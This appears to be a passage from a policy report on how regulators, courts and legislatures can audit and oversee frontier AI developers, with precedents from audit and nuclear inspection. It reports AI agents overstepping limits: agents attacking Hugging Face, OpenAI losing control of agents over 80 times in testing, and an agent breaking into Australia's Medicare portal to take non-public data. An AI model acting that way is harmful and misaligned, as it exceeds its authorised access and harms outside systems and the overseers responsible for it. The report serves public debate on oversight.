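The European Commission may struggle to go further over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The attack also happened three weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect.

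Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that the Act has at least some bearing on unreleased models. The Commission could also concentrate on duties that continued after 2 August, such as securing released models and reporting incidents that involved them. Until a court decides, the EU's strongest powers are least certain to apply to models that a company uses only internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise.

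### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further, but it is voluntary. Developers can use it to show they are meeting their legal duties.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release, unless the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. They are also excused if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

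The second exception is easy to use while there are few evaluators. A developer that gives an evaluator two weeks' notice may truthfully report that nobody suitable was available. The Commission could check this by asking when the search began, who declined and why.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act or failing to cooperate with the Commission, but not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that abandons outside testing must still show another way of meeting its duty to evaluate, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

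### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose information. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

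The law does not let authorities test a model or require developers to hire an auditor. It does require a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtains a subpoena within that period will therefore know what to ask for.

The 2025 drafts of two other California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Neither draft would have required developers to undergo certification or an audit.

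New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and also does not require audits. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a frontier developer to admit an outside auditor before then.

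### Federal promises and a federal bill

In the United States, federal oversight of frontier models before release depends on developers' agreement, as it does in Britain. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

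The accord has the auditor assess only whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a developer that intended to check 1% of its agents' sessions and did so, even if 1% was far too little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no auditor and sets no method. The accord includes no promise to publish anything.

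The text concedes that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress already had a bill that would do more, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, and would replace varying state rules with national ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

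Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safety measures adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if their work proved poor (Fathom, 2026). Fathom, which has long promoted this model, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

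The FRONTIER Act is still a bill and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. OpenAI supports its audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

| | What the authority can get | Testing and entry | If the developer refuses | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents and any information needed to assess compliance | Can test, with access to weights and code; no express right of entry | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model | 2 August 2026 |
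| EU AI Act, most systems built on the company's own model | Documents and interviews | Can inspect premises | Fines and periodic penalties | 27 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | Neither | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
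| US and UK institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Can test by agreement | Nothing | Already operating |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Neither | Nothing | 29 September 2026 |

### What investigators can add after an incident

Prosecutors and consumer protection agencies don't need an AI law to investigate an AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November under two much older kinds of law. He used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

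Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

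The investigation has already added to the public record. OpenAI's September reports covered only six cases of misbehaviour. According to the state's complaint, the company then told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were attacks on outsiders, but a reader who knew only of the six cases would have badly underestimated the problem.

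A lawsuit can provide access to evidence that METR's agreement excluded. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Employees who lied would be committing a crime, whereas lying to an evaluator might only get them fired. The lawyers could ask who approved the restart on 7 July, four days before the attack began, and what happened to the warnings that two employees reportedly gave executives.

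The fines would not trouble OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about what the company gave METR in computing credits to investigate the same attack. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people who relied on a misleading statement. The other remedies matter more: Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order requiring it to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

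In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It has not publicly accused any of them of breaking the law. The FTC can demand documents and testimony before it brings a case, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Since it polices deceptive claims, it could ask whether a company had evidence for what it told customers in its system cards.

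The FTC's power to act against false claims might give the White House Accord some legal force. The agency has taken action against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. A developer that falsely advertised having an independent auditor could face a similar case. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring, and its leaders are appointed by the president, who described the accord as "self-policing".

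Investigations after the fact also have limits. They usually start once something has gone wrong in public, so an investigator can find out why agents attacked Hugging Face but could not have prevented the attack. Investigations can also take years, courts can seal the best evidence to protect trade secrets, and a settlement can end a case before anyone establishes what happened.

### Should audits be compulsory?

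Compulsory audits would look at developers before an incident, and include those that would never volunteer.

| | Outside audit or evaluation | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not compulsory; the Code's signatories commit to it, with exceptions | Code published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Not compulsory; developers describe any use of outsiders | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not compulsory | January 2027 |
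| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year | 2028 |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not enforceable | September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compulsory for the largest developers | Only if Congress passes it |

The main argument for compulsion is that developers can stay out of voluntary schemes. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code, and any company in METR's industry-wide assessment could have withdrawn without readers finding out. Evaluators who depend on an invitation have also admitted to softening their reports so that developers would keep working with them. If the law required an audit, a developer could still dispute the terms, but it could no longer threaten to go without one.

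Cost is the weakest objection for leading developers. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would have charged each of them $10 million to $50 million, which is very little compared with what they spend on computing. The same charge could ruin a start-up. SB 53 avoids this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an audit law could do the same. Staff time and delay may cost a large developer more than the auditor's fee, particularly if it has to wait for approval to release a model while a rival releases one.

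A much stronger objection is that standards are immature. The FRONTIER Act would have someone decide whether a developer's measures adequately reduce catastrophic risk. But METR could not narrow its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon to within a factor of twenty, and no audit can yet rule out deception by the company. An honest auditor might have to decline to make that decision today, while a less honest one would approve the measures and give the developer a government-licensed certificate of safety based on very little evidence.

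Auditors can answer many useful questions without mature science. They can establish whether a developer followed its own safety policy, whether its monitoring covered all its agents, whether it reported every incident it was legally required to report, and whether its published summary matches the private evidence. METR has answered similar questions at Anthropic and OpenAI. A first audit law should require answers to these questions, and should require any overall judgment of risk to include a statement of how confident the auditor is.

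Opponents also fear box-ticking, and there is evidence for this concern from New York City. Since 2023 the city has required annual bias audits of automated tools that employers use to choose staff. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The city lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered, so an outsider can't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or exempt. A threshold based on revenue and computing power leaves a frontier developer much less room to decide it is exempt.

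A developer that cannot avoid an audit may still try to make it meaningless by negotiating a narrow scope or choosing an undemanding auditor. A law can counter this by setting a minimum scope, requiring auditors to publish their reasons, and letting a public body repeat some of their checks. It must also set out what happens after a bad report. Fathom's complaint about the FRONTIER Act is relevant here, because if an auditor found that a monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts, the government would need the power to order a repair before anything went wrong.

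The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and the EU could take the same approach to AI. Illinois has given itself until 2028 to begin AI audits. That is long enough to train auditors and try out methods, but today's models will be several generations old by then, and any standard that lawmakers wrote into the statute would probably be out of date before the first audit began.

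## How public oversight is delayed or blocked, and what has overcome it

Illinois law requires yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, but Congress could block them before they begin. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lawyers could argue at length over whether a law that a state has passed but not yet applied is "new".

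Legislators can take away an overseer's legal power or never grant it. A government can also leave the agency responsible without money or a leader, and the agency may be unable to hire people with the skills to use its power. A developer can stall an individual inquiry. Some of these obstacles are deliberate and others result from ordinary bureaucracy. They need different remedies, since a heavy fine may persuade a company to open its files but won't make a government department deal with its correspondence.

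### Preempting state laws and postponing others

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws with federal law, known as preemption, have had little success. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed. Republican leaders then planned to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

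President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without going through Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and much of this one stalled. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the onerous laws but hadn't done so by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

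Lawsuits may have been more effective. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that the Electronic Privacy Information Center says removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the suits may only have sped up changes he already wanted.

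Supporters of preemption mostly argue that state rules conflict and make the US less competitive. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "50 different state regulatory regimes" threatened innovation and America's lead in AI, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The framework the White House sent Congress in March would let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to children but bar them from regulating AI development, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

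Frontier safety laws conflict much less than laws in some other fields, where conflicting rules are a real problem. A developer that can meet New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents can easily meet California's longer one. By contrast, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, CCIA's Matt Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they may keep to do it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but very few of those concern audits or catastrophic risk.

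Preemption could strengthen oversight if Congress replaced the state laws with something stronger. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would have checked the largest developers every six months. Fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). No state law is nearly as strong. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to any three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The audits would also have expired along with the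 freeze unless Congress renewed them.

Technology companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

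The campaign money did not produce a Congress eager to override state laws, whatever its effect on individual races. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's ban into a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan had not released the full text.

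A federal law that set only minimum requirements would probably protect the Illinois audits, as long as it was clear which law was stricter. If a state required yearly audits of a whole company and a federal law required audits of its safety plan every six months, the state law would be stricter in scope and the federal law in frequency.

Britain and the European Union have delayed their own laws. In July 2024 the new British government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers first delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, then decided to write a broader one. The EU postponed its duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's main reason was that the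 technical standards companies needed were not ready, though large European companies had also lobbied for a two-year pause. The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers.

### A testing centre with no permanent head

CAISI kept testing models by agreement throughout 2026, but the White House took away much of its independence and nearly all of its ability to speak publicly. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

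| 2026 | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | He had worked for Anthropic |
| May | The centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web | The White House was still completing an executive order |
| June | Officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models | They were putting the order into effect and wanted security to count for more |
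| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months | An official said the appointment had always been temporary |
| November | Two former officials said staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office | None |

Burns's removal was deliberate. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. Fall's departure may have been routine. According to the official's account in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), the acting head, Arvind Raman, was already interviewing or otherwise evaluating candidates for the permanent post. The post was still empty four months later.

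The order to stop publishing was also deliberate, but it had a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help attackers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials such as Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, wanted security agencies to have more say. These concerns justify withholding details but hardly justify withholding every assessment, because Britain's institute works closely with the country's cyber-security agency and still publishes findings. OpenAI was among those asking the administration to preserve the centre's role.

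According to the Associated Press, some people think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, which the AP puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute at almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The June draft bill would have raised the centre's funding tenfold.

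The White House has given AI policy to people who already have other jobs. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that on 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". DiMolfetta's (2026) *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* reports that in November Clayton took on a third role, as interim head of the White House cyber office, while a nominee awaited Senate confirmation. Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the force's effort to keep American AI ahead, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

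Long leadership vacancies are common at federal agencies, and many have nothing to do with the agency's work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, has lacked a confirmed director since January 2025. One senator reportedly blocked a nominee because the government had cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*. A vacancy at CAISI is therefore weak evidence of obstruction by itself, much weaker than the removal of a qualified director and the ban on publication.

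Government shutdowns are another ordinary cause of delay. The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 lasted 43 days. In a June order, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary testing up to 30 days before release to other partners. If a similar shutdown furloughed the testers, a developer could submit a model and release it before they returned to work.

The EU's AI Office has more people, but not all of them work on oversight. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but only one of the five original units dealt with AI safety. Others funded research or promoted the use of AI.

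### Hiring people who can do the work

Pay is the simplest obstacle. Salaries for most American civil servants are capped a little below $200,000, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in 2025 at $315,000 to $560,000. Britain's institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is exceptional for its civil service but still far below what a developer would pay. Some good researchers accept lower pay because they believe in the work, but an agency can't count on finding dozens of them.

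Security vetting can add months to hiring. In early 2025, the American government took about eight months on average to complete a top-secret clearance. At the 2026 pace of releases, three leading models could come out while a recruit waits. Most federal civil service jobs are also open only to American citizens, which excludes many of the field's researchers. An agency that needs help quickly can assign uncleared staff to tests that don't require classified information, such as checking whether a company's monitoring covers all its agents.

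Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to relax. American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, which is a problem for recruits who still hold a developer's shares. Nobody has shown that Burns broke any such rule. The White House could have let him stay and excluded him from work on Anthropic's models, though a director who can't work on one of the two most prominent developers would have to delegate many decisions to a deputy.

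Governments can also keep foreign overseers out. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, and four campaigners from entering the country. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The US is not publicly known to have barred anyone from the AI Office. If it did, European examiners could still test a model remotely, but they couldn't travel to San Francisco to question engineers, even if invited.

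### The Medicare portal

A well-staffed agency can still learn of an incident too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out an unusually exact timeline, based on documents the Australian government released on 23 November.

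| Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
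| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the breach, measured in a single time zone. The count is 84 days when using the American date of the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email, 10 September.

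OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack, so the first 54 days look like poor monitoring. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had broken into a foreign government's server and could have sent a short warning while it continued to investigate. When it did write, it used an email address meant for tips from the public. The email reported a "security vulnerability", said that an OpenAI model had used it to read files and create one, and offered a briefing. A company that wanted a quick response would have telephoned someone, but the published timeline doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide the breach.

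The government was responsible for the remaining two weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained that OpenAI took until 10 September to give "any notification at all" and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

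Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. Some of the early reassurance went too far. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said the agent's contact with three other sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

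A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the limit New York will apply, its report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email but still 57 days after the breach. To shorten the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems. A notice also has to reach someone who will read it, so governments should name a contact on duty at all hours. Australia has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

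### A late answer with serious consequences

Governments sometimes respond severely when a developer is slow to answer. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave the White House a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to its Mythos model, and officials approved it. The company later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access. Officials said in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* that Anthropic then took days to identify them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Weeks later, after Amazon reported a security flaw, the administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew its newest model three days after releasing it widely. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name and said the administration threatened export controls only after Amazon's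 report.

The episode shows that an American government can make a frontier developer act within days. But Anthropic had no published deadline to meet, and no rule specified the consequences of being late. Five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter of 3 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A developer that can't predict the penalty has less reason to disclose its next mistake early.

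### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors freely examine audit firms on its territory, until a published penalty eventually overcame the refusal. Since 2002, American law has provided for inspections of the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. The PCAOB, the audit regulator Congress created after Enron, carries out these inspections. China argued that audit papers could contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to investigate on its territory. As a result, American investors were buying shares in Chinese companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not check.

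Negotiation and ordinary penalties achieved little. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for enforcement cases but did not cover regular inspections. In 2015, the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms each paid $500,000 to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over withheld papers. The affiliates feared that handing over the papers would break Chinese law, so a bigger fine might not have worked either.

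Then in April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, revealed that employees had invented sales worth about $310 million. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the following month without opposition, and Trump signed it on 18 December. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms in that country.
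2. The SEC publishes the names of listed companies that use those firms.
3. If a company is on the list for three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares. Congress later cut this to two years.

The threat applied to more than 250 Chinese companies listed in the United States, which gave them a strong reason to press Beijing for a deal. The PCAOB issued its finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, and the SEC named the first companies in March 2022. In April, China proposed dropping its rule that Chinese regulators must lead on-site inspections. On 26 August, it signed an agreement under which the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and could see complete audit papers and interview staff.

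The PCAOB tested the promise before accepting it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting one KPMG firm and one PwC firm, and on 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had complete access. Inspectors could read some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not copy it. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

Some companies escaped oversight by leaving the market. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If an overseer's only penalty is exclusion from a market, it can do little about companies that are willing to leave.

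### How Iran removed experienced inspectors

Iran's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, lets it object to an individual inspector even after accepting that person. The agency must then propose someone else. On 16 September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, announced that Iran had used this right to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the core group with the most experience in Iran. He called this "disproportionate and unprecedented", but conceded that the agreement formally allowed it. Iran said it was exercising its rights and accused the United States and three European countries of using the agency for political ends.

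The agency still had other inspectors in Iran, so it continued its work, but with less expertise. The right to propose replacements is much less useful when few people understand uranium enrichment well enough to notice something odd in a plant. Iran could also object to the replacements. In November 2024 it agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors, but did not accept them after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran.

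If a country's repeated refusals impede inspections, the agreement lets the director general refer the matter to the board, which represents 35 countries. But the agreement doesn't say how many refusals are too many or how soon the board must act, and the board's members have to agree on a response.

Iran did eventually face an automatic penalty under its separate 2015 nuclear deal. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran had broken the deal, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a friendly country couldn't protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency, which did not regain full access after the sanctions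 returned.

China could avoid its penalty by taking one clearly defined step, and its own companies wanted it to do so. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions and had little reason to believe that readmitting inspectors would end the pressure.

### What an AI overseer could copy

| | PCAOB and China | IAEA and Iran | A version for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Three years, later two | 30 days to answer a proposed inspector, but none for ending a dispute | A fixed number of days to answer each request |
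| Consequence | The SEC had to ban trading | The board had to agree on a response | The developer can't release its next model until it has given access |
| Replacement inspectors | The PCAOB sent its own staff | Iran could reject replacements too | The developer can reject one person with reasons, but must admit another with the same expertise |
| Public notice | A published finding, then a list of companies | A public statement by the director general | The overseer publishes what it requested and what it didn't get |

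Public notice is the easiest of these to adopt because an overseer needs no legal power to say that a developer refused a request, as long as its contract allows it. CAISI could do this now if the White House let it publish. An automatic consequence would probably achieve more, since officials would have no power to waive it even if the developer lobbied them. But it could also punish a developer for an honest dispute about scope, so a judge or independent panel should be able to settle such disputes within days. The overseer also needs a deadline so that it can't hold up a release by being slow.

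AI oversight can't wait as long as inspectors did in the Chinese case. Even after Congress passed the law, they took almost two years to start work. That delay was tolerable because American rules require auditors to keep their papers for seven years, and an old audit can still show whether an audit firm does its job. By contrast, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack within weeks. An AI law would therefore have to require developers to preserve models and logs as soon as an overseer asks for them, before anyone argues about access.

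Delaying a release also doesn't affect a developer that uses its model only internally. Such a developer is in much the same position as PetroChina after it left the New York Stock Exchange. The overseer would need a penalty that affects internal use, such as a court order to stop running the model on the work in question.

The United States could also tolerate losing some Chinese listings, but suspending a leading American AI developer would hurt its customers and might help Chinese competitors, so officials who worry about competitiveness may never do it. A smaller penalty that the government is willing to impose, such as a daily fine that rises the longer the developer refuses, may work better than a ban that everyone expects it to waive.

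PCAOB inspectors also had established audit standards, and the IAEA can measure how far uranium has been enriched. An AI evaluator who gains access may still not know how to interpret what they find. But access is easier to compel from an AI developer, because a court in California can order OpenAI to hand over a file, whereas China and Iran are sovereign states.

### When the government is the obstacle

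Neither precedent helps when a government silences its own inspectors, as the White House did with CAISI. In that case, someone else with authority has to ask questions. Senator Fatima Payman did this in Australia, and her request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach.

American legislators have had less success. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, and in November the Associated Press reported that the White House would not answer specific questions about the centre. On 19 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, publicly demanded that the commerce and energy secretaries give overdue answers to oversight requests, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Because Democrats were in the minority,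 they could not compel answers.

From January they will control the committees that issue subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they will issue many. The government can still resist subpoenas for a long time. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

Congress can compel companies more easily than the executive branch because companies have no executive privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some internal advice from Congress. A committee that wants to know what CAISI found in a model might therefore do better to ask the developer what CAISI told it. But the White House may learn of the request before the developer replies. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to work with it on the reply, according to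 a news summary published beside Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech*.
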